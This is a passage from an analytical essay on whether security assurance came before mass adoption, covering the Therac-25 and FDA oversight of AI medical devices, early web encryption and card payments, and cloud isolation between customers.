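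Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six known overdoses, at hospitals in Georgia, Ontario, Texas and Washington State. At least three patients died from them. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed corrections made during that time. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The operator, who was used to harmless error messages, told the machine to proceed, and it fired again. Investigators later estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

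The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program used a variable to record whether it still had to check the turntable. Zero meant that no check was necessary. The program added one to the variable on every pass instead of setting it to one. The variable could hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the program skipped the check.

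After the Tyler accidents, a physicist found that the older Therac-20's software had the same data-entry fault. The fault blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers but did not overdose anyone, because the hardware stopped the beam. This protection had hidden the software fault, so the Therac-20's good record was poor evidence that its code was safe to use without the hardware.

AECL could sell the Therac-25 in the United States through premarket notification instead of full premarket approval. After the first accidents, it told hospitals that overdoses were impossible. It blamed one accident on a faulty switch and said its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it had never reproduced the fault. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and, after the second Yakima accident, asked hospitals to stop routine treatment with it. AECL then added independent hardware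 that could shut off the beam.

Regulators also changed how they dealt with software, partly because of the Therac-25. A 1990 law required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries from devices. In 1991 the FDA published guidance on reviewing computer-controlled devices, and from 1997 it required manufacturers of most higher-risk devices to document and test their designs, including software. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for programmable medical systems in 1996 and another for developing and maintaining medical software in 2006.

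### Security flaws in devices already on sale

These rules dealt mainly with accidents. In 2008 academic researchers showed that they could use radio equipment to read data from an implanted defibrillator, change its settings and make it deliver a shock. Its designers had concentrated on reliability and paid much less attention to attackers.

More flaws emerged in devices the FDA had already allowed onto the market. In 2015 the agency advised hospitals to stop using the Symbiq, a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, because an attacker could reach it through the hospital network and change the dose. In 2017 about 465,000 American patients had pacemakers that needed a software update to block unauthorised commands. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attacker using either flaw.

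The FDA issued non-binding cybersecurity guidance for manufacturers in 2014. Congress later made cybersecurity evidence compulsory through section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to applications submitted from 29 March 2023. The section covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must plan how to find and fix flaws after sale, show that their development process gives reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components.

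A legal requirement for security review came after researchers had demonstrated attacks on medical devices and millions of connected ones were already in use, but before any widely known disaster. It did not require owners to replace the devices they already had. Hospitals keep expensive equipment for many years, so some will go on using devices that were never reviewed.

### AI-enabled devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most analyse medical images. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised 331 in 2025, more than in any earlier year. The list shows which products companies may sell, but not how many hospitals use them.

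None of the listed devices used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, although people already ask general-purpose chatbots for health advice.

Nearly all of the AI devices came through the 510(k) route, so their makers did not have to test them on patients in advance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 505 of 903 devices (56%) had a reported clinical performance study, but such a study may only compare the software's answers with those of doctors on stored scans.

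*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered trials that followed patients forward in time, and just three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. Such a search can miss trials that do not name the product, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall result.

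Two studies examined whether untested devices do worse after sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls began within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and date.

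Ren and colleagues followed their 903 devices from authorisation to recall or August 2024, and counted 43 recalled devices.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The threefold difference between the first two rows shrinks once the analysis accounts for other features of the devices. Software sold with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail in ways unrelated to AI. In Ren and colleagues' model, a typical device with no other warning signs has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap almost completely.

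Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A company may recall a device for a minor fault, while a program that misses tumours may never be recalled because nobody notices the errors. The two studies suggest that clinical testing is worth requiring, but they do not show how many recalls it would prevent.

Set beside the Dalkon Shield, AI-enabled devices show how much the legal order has changed.

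| | Dalkon Shield in the US | AI-enabled devices in the US |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | January 1971 | About 1995 |
| First working protection | None before withdrawal | Doctors checking the results, from the start |
| First independent check | None before sale | FDA review, usually before sale |
| First binding requirement | 1976, after withdrawal | 1976, before the first device |
| First widely known serious incident | Deaths and infections, by 1974 | None comparable |
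| Mass adoption | Before mid-1974 | Unclear |

For AI medical devices, assurance formally came before adoption, but the check was often a comparison with an older product. Companies have therefore been able to sell hundreds of AI devices without evidence that they improve patients' health, which makes it doubtful that buyers wait for strong evidence.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what companies should submit and how they should manage AI devices over their lifetime. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

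The FDA has moved faster to reduce review. On 6 January 2026 it revised its guidance on software that advises doctors and on wellness products such as fitness trackers. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the agency will no longer enforce its rules against some programs that calculate a patient's risk. One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours still needs review, because the doctor would have little time to check the reasoning.

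A wearable device may also estimate blood pressure without FDA review if the maker sells it only for wellness and makes no medical claims. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers at a firm that advises device companies, thought the old policy was too cautious in places. But they questioned whether the agency had put innovation ahead of patient safety, since badly validated risk scores could mislead doctors. On the same day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026).

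The FDA is still collecting opinions on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, review them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It announced a discussion paper on these questions on 18 August (FDA, 2026).

### What review costs patients

The best argument for lighter review is that when a useful device arrives late, sick people miss out on its benefits in the meantime. In a 2010 survey of about 200 American device companies, Makower, Meer and Denend found that new devices reached American patients an average of about two years later than patients elsewhere. Industry groups supported the survey, and companies with bad experiences of the FDA may have been more likely to answer. But Europe did let many devices onto the market sooner, because it generally did not require proof that they helped patients.

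Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often devices turn out to be harmful and how long the harm would last. In a simple model, review saves more lives than it costs if

pHD > (1 − p)BT

where p is the chance that a new device is harmful, H is the number of deaths a harmful one would cause each year, and D is the number of years before somebody removed it from use. B is the number of lives that a good device would save each year, and T is the delay in years. The model assumes that review catches every harmful device.

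Suppose that one device in ten is harmful, that a good one saves 100 lives a year and that review takes two years. The expected loss from the delay is 0.9 × 100 × 2, or 180 lives. If a harmful device would kill 300 people a year, review is worth the delay only if the harm would otherwise continue for more than six years. That could easily happen with an implant, which is hard to remove and may take years to fail. A company can correct software much faster once somebody has noticed the fault.

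Europe's system was faster, but Hwang and colleagues (2016) found that safety alerts or recalls later affected 27% of high-risk devices that went on sale there first, compared with 14% of those that went on sale first in the United States. Companies may have taken their riskier products to Europe first, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

Grennan and Town (2020) weighed the benefits of testing against the delay it causes for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open. Europe admitted stents with less testing, while the United States required large trials. The pattern of use suggested that doctors learned something valuable from the American trials. In their model, American requirements were about as strict as they should have been, and European patients would have gained from more testing despite the delay. This is some of the best evidence that assurance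 can increase the use of a good product, although European doctors were already using stents without that assurance.

A compromise may be possible for AI, because hospitals can test a program while they use it. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and reduced the number of scan readings by 44%. Keeping a system that good off the market would do harm, but so would assuming that every similar product works as well. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming evidence. Hospitals would get promising devices early, and companies would still have a reason to finish the trials.

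## Encryption and card payments on the web

Opening an online shop in 1994 required no government permission, so the early web shows more directly than medical devices do what buyers and sellers would accept without proof of safety. Security-first writers also cite this example most often. The startup newsletter credits both the browser's lock icon and the card industry's data rules, but these arrived ten years apart. Netscape, which made the most popular early browser, introduced its encryption system in late 1994. The card companies issued their joint rules in December 2004, when Americans were already spending tens of billions of dollars a year online.

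### What the lock icon means

Netscape's system was SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), a set of rules for a private exchange between a browser and a website's server. Its modern successor is TLS (Transport Layer Security), and web addresses that begin with "https" use it. In the original design, a connection starts like this:

1. The browser and the server agree on which encryption methods to use.
2. The server sends a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to a particular web address. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.
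3. The browser checks the certificate, makes up a secret number, encrypts it with the public key and sends it.
4. Both sides calculate the same temporary keys from the secret number and use them to encrypt everything that follows. Each message also carries a code that shows whether anyone has altered it.

Newer versions establish the secret number differently, but the purpose is the same. An eavesdropper sees only scrambled data, and an impostor without the private key cannot complete the connection.

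Encryption protects the card number only until it reaches the shop. The shop then decrypts the number and may keep it in a file that anyone who breaks into its computer can read. The certificate shows who controls the web address, but that could be a swindler. MasterCard was already worried about stored numbers in 1995. In *Electronic Commerce Protocols and Competitive Strategies*, Reagle and Leida (1995) quote a MasterCard senior vice president who did not want 100,000 merchants keeping customers' card numbers on their computers.

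### Evidence that people wanted encryption first

The first retail sale on the internet to use readily available strong encryption apparently took place on 11 August 1994, according to *Attention Shoppers*, a New York Times report (Lewis, 1994). Phil Brandenberger bought a Sting CD from a company called Net Market for $12.48 plus shipping, and software encrypted his Visa number before sending it. Lewis wrote that experts had long seen such security as necessary before internet sales could become common. Cathy Medich, who ran an industry group called CommerceNet, told him that "most companies want the security prior to doing major commitments" to electronic commerce.

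Medich's group was developing its own security standard, so it had an interest in making that claim. The sale was also closer to a demonstration than to ordinary shopping. Brandenberger needed a Unix workstation and special software. The History of the Web adds that he was an old college friend of Net Market's chief executive, whom he had to phone for help with the set-up.

In September 1995 USA Today and the research firm Intelliquest asked 427 computer users which ways of paying they trusted. Only 5% trusted sending a card number over the internet, according to *USA Today on Fear of Credit Cards over Net* (Futplex, 1995), a summary on a mailing list. But only 31% trusted giving a card number over the phone, and catalogue companies had been taking phone orders for years, so the answers are a poor guide to what people would buy.

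A later survey gives better evidence that encryption mattered. In October 1996, Georgia Tech asked web users to rate ways of buying on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning they were more likely to use the method. Georgia Tech's *Security Bulleted List* reports scores of 3.6 for a toll-free phone call, 3.5 for secure online payment and 1.9 for sending a card number by email. Encryption had apparently made online payment about as acceptable as the phone, while most users still avoided sending a card number unprotected.

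Netscape evidently expected this demand. Its founders started the company in April 1994 and had a first specification of SSL by the autumn. They built SSL into a browser that many people could download free, so shoppers had nothing extra to install. *Paying through the Net*, a 1996 article, links Netscape's success partly to encryption, but adds that some companies skipped encryption software because it took too long to set up.

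Shoppers' fear persisted after encryption became available. In January 1996, more than a year after Netscape introduced SSL, The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberspace Experts Seek to Allay Concerns About Credit Cards* reported that fear was still stalling the boom in online sales that many companies had expected. Experts told the newspaper that sending a card number over the internet was as safe as ordering a sweater by phone.

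### Selling without encryption

Net Market had been selling CDs, flowers and books for several months before Brandenberger's purchase. Those earlier customers did not use encryption, though Lewis does not say how they paid. Other shops took card numbers over the web with no protection. Herzberg (1995) quotes a mailing-list exchange from May 1995 in which one member called this practice "common and becoming more common" and another agreed.

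By late 1995 about 14% of web users had bought something over the internet, according to a Nielsen survey cited by Reagle and Leida. Critics said a Nielsen survey from that year had reached too many affluent technology users. Some of the purchases must have used SSL, which was widely used by then. The figure implies that millions of people may have shopped online while the technology was still immature, but it doesn't measure how many did so without encryption.

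First Virtual, a payment company, is a clearer test because it deliberately avoided encryption. Its founders describe the system in *Perils and Pitfalls of Practical Cybercommerce* (Borenstein et al., 1996). A customer gave First Virtual a card number once, through an automated phone call, and received a personal code to use online. When somebody used the code to buy something, First Virtual emailed the customer, who could answer "yes", "no" or "fraud". It charged the card only if the customer answered "yes". A thief who intercepted the code would also have needed to read and answer the victim's email.

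The system opened to the public on 15 October 1994. Borenstein et al. report that users and transactions doubled every six weeks for most of the first year. A full year of growth at that rate would be about a 400-fold increase, though from a very small start. Borenstein et al. also report fraud rates low enough to excite their banking partners.

This is the company's own account. The first version of the system also handled only information, such as articles and software. A seller who went unpaid for a digital article lost no physical goods, so the risk was unusually low. First Virtual's system closed in 1998. David Weisman of the research firm Forrester told American Banker, in *First Virtual Goes Off-Line To Secure On-Line Payments*, that it had been obsolete "since encryption was put on the Internet".

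First Virtual's early growth shows that people would pay online without encrypted card entry if they had some other protection. Its failure suggests that they preferred encryption when it was available, but the reason may have been convenience. Typing a card number into a form is quicker than registering by phone and then confirming every purchase by email.

### Breaking a 40-bit key

Early SSL was also weak, partly because of American law. The government treated strong encryption as a potential weapon and restricted its export, so Netscape's international browser could keep only 40 bits of each key secret. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, which makes the number of 40-bit keys

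2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a member of a mailing list for encryption enthusiasts, posted a scrambled order and challenged other people to read it. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, spread the work over about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, which together tried about 850,000 keys a second. At that speed,

1,099,511,627,776 ÷ 850,000 ≈ 1,290,000 seconds, or about 15 days

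would be enough to try every key. On average a search finds the right key halfway through, after about seven and a half days. Doligez found it in eight, after trying slightly more than half. His announcement, which a mailing-list user called That Whispering Wolf reposted as *SSL message broken* (1995), reveals an order from a Mr Cosmic Kumquat of SSL Trusters Inc. He advised people not to trust their card numbers to the export version. The user who reposted the announcement pointed out that Wells Fargo had just started letting customers manage their bank accounts through Netscape's browser.

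Netscape estimated in *Netsacpe's Offical Response* (1995) that the attack had used about $10,000 of computing power to read one message, and concluded that 40-bit encryption was good enough for ordinary card purchases. Its marketing chief said that to steal card numbers, "you'd be better off working in a shoe store" (Sandberg, 1995, *French Hacker Cracks Netscape Code, Shrugging Off U.S. Encryption Scheme*).

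The price was debatable. Doligez had used idle machines, and in late August 1995 a group of 201 volunteers working over the internet broke a second message in 31.8 hours. Even so, Netscape was right that thieves could not make money this way. SSL combined the 40 secret bits with 88 public bits that changed with every message, so an attacker could not test one key against a thousand intercepted orders at once and had to start again for each card number. The computer scientist Peter Gutmann, posting as pgut001 (1996), agreed with Netscape on this in *A history of Netscape/MSIE problems*.

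The American version of the browser kept all 128 bits of the key secret, which multiplied the work of trying every key by 2⁸⁸. The same machines would have needed more than 10²⁵ years. Netscape used the publicity to campaign against the export rules, and asked readers of its reply to help lobby the government. Industry executives also said that electronic commerce could grow much more slowly without strong encryption abroad. This was another claim that security had to come first, and they may have made it because they believed it or because it suited their interests.

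### Predictable random numbers

A long key is useful only if an attacker cannot guess it. In September 1995, weeks after Doligez's announcement, the Berkeley graduate students Goldberg and Wagner showed that Netscape's keys were easy to guess, including the 128-bit ones. As they explain in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, computers follow fixed instructions and so cannot produce truly random numbers by calculation alone. Programs instead scramble a starting number called a seed. If two computers scramble the same seed in the same way, they produce the same key.

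On Unix computers, Netscape's browser made its seed from the time of day and two identification numbers that the computer gives to running programs. Anyone with an account on the same computer could look up those numbers. An attacker could also learn the time to within a second by watching network traffic. The only unknown was the exact microsecond, which left one million possible keys. An ordinary workstation could test them all in about 25 seconds.

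An attacker elsewhere also had to guess the identification numbers, but these were fairly predictable. Goldberg and Wagner estimated that even this attack should take only minutes. The Windows and Macintosh versions had the same kind of flaw.

Doligez attacked a key length that everybody knew was short. Goldberg and Wagner had to take the program apart to find a mistake that no customer could have detected from the product description. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security, which supplied Netscape's encryption methods, said he had offered to review the product before its first release but Netscape declined. After the flaw became public, Netscape fixed it, published the source code of the correction and asked RSA for a review.

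SSL's design also had faults. According to Gutmann's history, somebody broke the first version within ten minutes of its unveiling. Wagner and Schneier's *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol* describes a serious flaw in version 2.0, by then the usual standard on the web. An attacker who could alter traffic could edit the list of encryption methods sent in the opening exchange, making a browser and a server use weak export encryption even when both supported strong encryption. Version 3.0 fixed this by making both sides check, at the end of the exchange, that they had seen the same messages.

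In 1995 the web had SSL but little assurance that it worked. Most of the early evidence came from outsiders who attacked it uninvited. Their attacks also roughly tested the necessity claim, because they suddenly gave shoppers good reasons to doubt SSL. Gutmann thought the attacks had severely reduced enthusiasm for online commerce and made companies more cautious. Shoppers, however, do not seem to have lost confidence for long. Between autumn 1995 and autumn 1996, respondents to Georgia Tech's surveys became slightly less likely to give security as a main reason for not buying online. Their preference for phone orders over secure online payment also shrank, from 0.4 points to 0.15. Netscape's quick repairs may have helped.

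### Who paid for fraud

Shoppers could take the risk partly because they would not bear most of the loss. Since 1970, American law has limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. The cardholder owes nothing for charges a thief makes after the bank learns of the theft.

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $100 camera online. In Reagle and Leida's example of a typical sale, the merchant receives $98, and the banks and the card network keep the other $2. When the real cardholder complains, the cardholder's bank removes the charge and recovers the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. This reversal is called a chargeback, and it leaves the merchant without the payment or the camera.

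Card companies already used this arrangement for phone orders, where the merchant never sees the card. *Electronic Commerce*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Auckland, and Jarupunphol and Mitchell's *Failures of SET Implementation* both say that merchants paid for this kind of fraud, but Reagle and Leida write that the risk fell on the banks. The accounts may differ partly because of timing, since a bank can pass the loss to a merchant only if the merchant can still pay.

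Some sellers offered to cover the customer's small remaining risk. The online mall eShop promised to repay any financial loss from using a card there. Its chief operating officer told The Christian Science Monitor that shoppers did not care about encryption, so the company would not try to explain it and would simply promise that they would not lose any money.

A limit on shoppers' losses, like the cap Congress put on nuclear investors' liability, led to some of the adoption that security-first writers attribute to assurance. A shopper who distrusted the web could still reasonably decide that a CD was worth a small risk of losing $50.

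### Why a more secure system failed

SSL left merchants with two problems that the card companies wanted to solve. A shop could not tell whether a customer was using a stolen number, and its own records of card numbers attracted thieves. In 1995 Visa and Microsoft developed one solution, while MasterCard, Netscape and IBM developed another. The two groups later combined their work in SET (Secure Electronic Transaction).

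With SET, the customer's computer encrypted an order in two parts. The merchant could read what the customer wanted to buy, but only the merchant's bank could read the card number. The customer also needed a digital certificate linked to the card, and wallet software that used the certificate to sign each order. A thief with only the card number could not sign an order. Jarupunphol and Mitchell considered SET arguably the most secure way to pay by card over the internet.

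Very few people used it. A shopper had to install the wallet and register for a certificate before buying anything, in return for protection against a loss that the law already limited to $50. Jeffrey Schiller recalled in a 2010 exchange on a cryptography mailing list (quoted in Wheeler and Wheeler, 2010) that merchants had to pay to upgrade their systems. They also risked losing customers without certificates to competitors.

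The banks' incentives were no better. According to *Electronic Commerce*, the customer's bank took on all the liability under SET, while the merchant's bank got all the benefit. The customer's bank also had to persuade cardholders to sign up. Reagle and Leida expected it to pay about $1 for each certificate, so a bank with five million cardholders would have spent about $5 million before preventing any fraud. Meanwhile, Visa and MasterCard could charge higher fees for ordinary online payments because they treated these as sales without the card present.

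SET was also slow and complicated. A purchase had 28 stages, and the messages were about 100 times as large as normal card messages. One of SET's main purposes was to hide card numbers from merchants, but merchants' banks often sent the numbers back to them after approving a sale, because many merchants used the numbers to identify customers in their databases.

Schiller remembered that merchants got no discount for using SET, but the Wheelers, who had worked on payment standards, wrote that a message marked as having passed the certificate check qualified for a lower fee. They recalled that payment network staff found messages with this mark even though nobody had done the check. If the Wheelers are right, the discount gave some merchants a reason to claim assurance that did not exist.

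The failure of SET counts against the claim that adoption depends on security. SET fixed real weaknesses in SSL, but most shoppers and merchants chose SSL. Although online shopping was already growing without SET when they wrote, Jarupunphol and Mitchell still thought that stronger security could increase confidence and sales, and suggested that governments could require SET or that browsers could include it.

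### Card-data rules and the thefts around them

Borenstein et al. warned in 1996 that the best encryption was useless if a criminal could steal the data after a merchant, payment processor or bank had decrypted it. A thief later stole card numbers from the online shop CD Universe without needing to break SSL, and published thousands of them in January 2000 after failing to extort money from the shop.

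Visa introduced security rules for merchants in 2001. In December 2004, the main card companies combined their rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It forbids merchants to keep a card's security code after the bank approves a sale, and requires them to make stored card numbers unreadable, limit access to card data, and test their systems regularly. An outside assessor checks the largest merchants every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. Merchants accept these rules in their contracts with banks, much as building owners accepted wiring rules to get fire insurance.

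Large thefts of card data continued. In 2005 intruders gained access to as many as 40 million card accounts at CardSystems, a payment processor that had kept data it should have deleted. In 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed the theft of more than 45 million card numbers, mostly from purchases in its shops. Heartland, another processor, announced in 2009 that intruders had captured card data as it crossed the company's network. Prosecutors later put the number of cards at about 130 million.

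Assessors had approved both CardSystems and Heartland before the thefts. An assessor, like a SOC 2 auditor of a cloud provider, examines a company's controls for a limited time and cannot know whether they will work every day afterwards. Visa argued that no breached company had been fully compliant at the time. That may have been true, but a merchant choosing a processor could see only that it had been approved, not whether it still followed the rules.

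These thefts show that millions of people used cards in shops and online while companies stored the numbers badly. Customers mostly kept buying, since they could get a new card and somebody else paid for the fraud. The rules may still have helped, but nobody knows how many other thefts they prevented.

### When encryption spread to the rest of the web

For years, most websites encrypted only the pages where people typed a password or card number. After a customer logged in, the site sent the browser an identifying code, called a cookie, which the browser returned with each request. On unencrypted pages, anyone on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie and use the account without the password.

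Security researchers had known for years that if a site left some of its pages unencrypted, someone on the same open Wi-Fi network could take over a user's account. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let people do this with a couple of clicks. Facebook began offering encryption for all its pages three months later and made it standard in 2013. Facebook already had hundreds of millions of users when Firesheep appeared, so its growth had not depended on encrypting every page.

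In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One was for Google, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran, where about 300,000 internet addresses may have been affected. Their browsers accepted DigiNotar's certificates, so they showed a normal secure connection. Outside auditors had approved the company, but investigators found that its critical servers were poorly protected. Browser makers stopped accepting its certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Browser makers later required certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs, so that website owners could look for false ones.

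Cost was another obstacle to encrypting every page. Website owners usually had to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it. In September 2015 the non-profit Internet Security Research Group began issuing free certificates through an automated service called Let's Encrypt. The encrypted share of Firefox connections worldwide rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years, and in the United States it is now close to 95% (Internet Security Research Group, 2025). Browser makers also began warning visitors about unencrypted pages during those years, so the increase was not due to Let's Encrypt alone.

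Even widely used encryption has to be replaced when its mathematics fails. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

### Did online shopping need encryption?

About half of American adults had bought something online by 2007, which serves here as the date of mass adoption.

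| | Card payments on the web in the US |
|---|---|
| First sale | By mid-1994 |
| First working protection | Net Market's encrypted sale, August 1994; SSL from late 1994 |
| First independent check | Outsiders' attacks on SSL, summer 1995 |
| First binding requirement | Visa's rules for merchants, 2001; joint card-industry rules, December 2004 |
| First widely known serious incident | CD Universe theft, January 2000 |
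| Mass adoption | 2007 |

Encryption came before the mass adoption of online shopping. SSL was available more than a decade before half of American adults had shopped online, and independent researchers found and publicised serious flaws early in that period. The card-data rules also came before mass adoption, but only by a few years, and after the first famous theft.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that people believed adoption depended on better security. Net Market, CommerceNet, Netscape and the card companies all acted as if customers would hold back without it, and many customers said in surveys that they would.

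The newsletter's strict version of the necessity claim is false. Online sales grew enormously before the joint card-data rules, so the rules cannot have been necessary for that growth. Encryption is harder to judge because it arrived within months of the first sales, leaving little time to see how far unencrypted shopping could grow. First Virtual and phone orders show that merchants had other ways to take payment, and the $50 limit kept customers' losses small. But these methods were less convenient, and Georgia Tech's respondents were far more willing to use secure online payment than to send a card number by email. Encryption therefore probably made online shopping grow faster, especially among cautious customers. It also came free with the browser, whereas SET required shoppers to do extra work.

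## Isolation between customers in the cloud

Cloud providers rent out computers and keep prices low partly by running several customers' programs on the same physical machine. A bank's program may share a processor with one from a customer who signed up that morning, so the provider has to stop each customer from reading or changing the others' data.

A program called a hypervisor provides most of the isolation between customers. It divides one computer into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. When a program in a virtual machine uses a memory address, the processor looks up the real location in a table that only the hypervisor can change. As long as the hypervisor never gives two customers the same piece of memory, neither can read the other's data directly.

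A mistake in the hypervisor may let a customer break out of a virtual machine and reach the rest of the computer. Even if the hypervisor has no flaws, information can leak between customers through shared hardware, which is called a side channel. One example is the cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data. A customer can fill the cache, wait a moment and measure how long it takes to read the same data again. Slow reads mean that another customer has been using that part of the cache, which gives a clue to what that customer is doing.

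Engineers had worked on both problems for decades before Amazon opened its cloud in 2006. One company had almost finished a hypervisor with much stronger evidence of its security than Amazon's had.

### The Orange Book and Digital's security kernel

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, named for the color of its cover, which set criteria for rating the security of computer systems. Manufacturers submitted their systems, and government evaluators gave each one a security rating.

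| Level | Main requirement added |
|---|---|
| D | None; for systems that failed to reach a higher level |
| C1 | Users log in and decide who may read their files |
| C2 | The system records what each user does |
| B1 | Files carry labels such as "secret", which users cannot override |
| B2 | The developer writes a formal security policy and searches for hidden channels |
| B3 | A security core small enough to test and analyse thoroughly |
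| A1 | A formal proof that the design follows the policy |

An A1 system had the same features as a B3 system but more assurance. Its developers had to prove the design mathematically, though they could use less formal arguments to show that the code matched it.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the world's largest computer makers, spent most of the 1980s building a hypervisor to meet A1. Its VAX security kernel could run several copies of Digital's operating systems on one machine, so a military office could keep secret and unclassified work apart without buying two computers. The kernel was good enough for its developers to do much of their own work on it. Outside customers were trying it when Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

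Paul Karger and the other designers blamed cost, delay and export rules. Assurance at this level was expensive, and it slowed every change because the developers had to revise the specification and recheck the design. Meanwhile, ordinary computers kept getting faster and gaining features. The US government also restricted exports of systems above level B2, which shrank the market that had to pay for the extra assurance. More than twenty years later, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko still drew lessons from the kernel's layered design in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012).

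Digital cancelled the kernel before it went on general sale, so the cancellation is evidence of what Digital expected customers to do. Sales of other systems were consistent with that expectation. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, sold only in small numbers. Digital's ordinary VMS system, rated C2, sold widely, and in 1987 the government made C2 the minimum for multi-user federal systems that handled sensitive information.

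Multics, an operating system from the 1960s that later earned a B2 rating, had also lost out to less secure competitors. Karger and Schell (2002) wrote that it was more secure than the systems in use in the early 2000s, even though a review almost thirty years earlier had found significant vulnerabilities in it. Few people bought these strong designs, as had happened with the card companies' SET.

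### Amazon opens without comparable proof

Amazon began renting out virtual machines in August 2006 through a service called EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud). It kept customers apart with a version of Xen, an open-source hypervisor that had no Orange Book rating or formal proof. A customer needed only an email address and a credit card, and a small machine cost 10 cents an hour.

When the research firm IDC surveyed 244 executives about cloud services in 2008, security topped their list of concerns, followed by performance and availability (*IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2*, 2008). Some respondents also worried that it would be hard to bring their systems back in-house. CRN's *IDC* reports that the same three concerns led again in 2009, when the firm surveyed 263 executives.

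Security Today's *Survey* (2010) describes a larger poll of 1,809 American members of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff. Nearly half thought the risks of the cloud outweighed its benefits, and only 10% said their organisations planned to use it for their most critical work. Network Computing's *IDC Survey* (2010) reports that IDC's chief analyst, Frank Gens, told a conference in June 2010 that "the worries outweigh the benefits right now".

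Sales grew rapidly anyway. IDC had forecast that cloud services would be worth $44.2 billion by 2013. In 2013, it estimated the market at $47.4 billion, though it may have changed what it counted. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), took in $7.9 billion in 2015, about 70% more than the year before.

The surveys and the sales figures are consistent if companies moved their less important work to the cloud first. A firm could test software or host a public website on EC2 while keeping its accounts on its own computers, and the ISACA answers suggest that many did. Some employees also ignored the official policy. Gartner's *Assessing the Security Risks of Cloud Computing*, from 2008, warned that business managers who used outside computing services without permission were creating unidentified risks. The IT staff who answered surveys therefore did not always decide whether to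 buy.

Many companies that hesitated over the cloud already trusted hypervisors in their own buildings, where every virtual machine was their own. Forrester's *Security Concerns Hinder Cloud Computing Adoption* found that 72% of large firms were using or upgrading server virtualisation, up from 54% in 2008. The hesitant companies worried about sharing a computer with strangers and handing their data to another company.

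### Landing beside a target

In most clouds, a customer cannot choose which physical machine to use or see who else is on it. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) showed that those other customers could be a real danger. It investigated whether an attacker with only the access of an ordinary EC2 customer could rent a virtual machine on the same computer as a chosen target.

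EC2's American region then had three zones and five sizes of virtual machine. Ristenpart and colleagues rented 20 machines of each size in each zone, 300 in all, and recorded their internal network addresses. The addresses followed a pattern, so a target's address suggested its zone and size. An attacker could rent machines of the same size in the same zone and use simple network checks to find out whether one was on the same physical server as the target.

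In some realistic situations, a few dollars was enough for a 40% chance of success. Amazon let each account run 20 machines at once by default, and 20 of the smallest cost $2 an hour.

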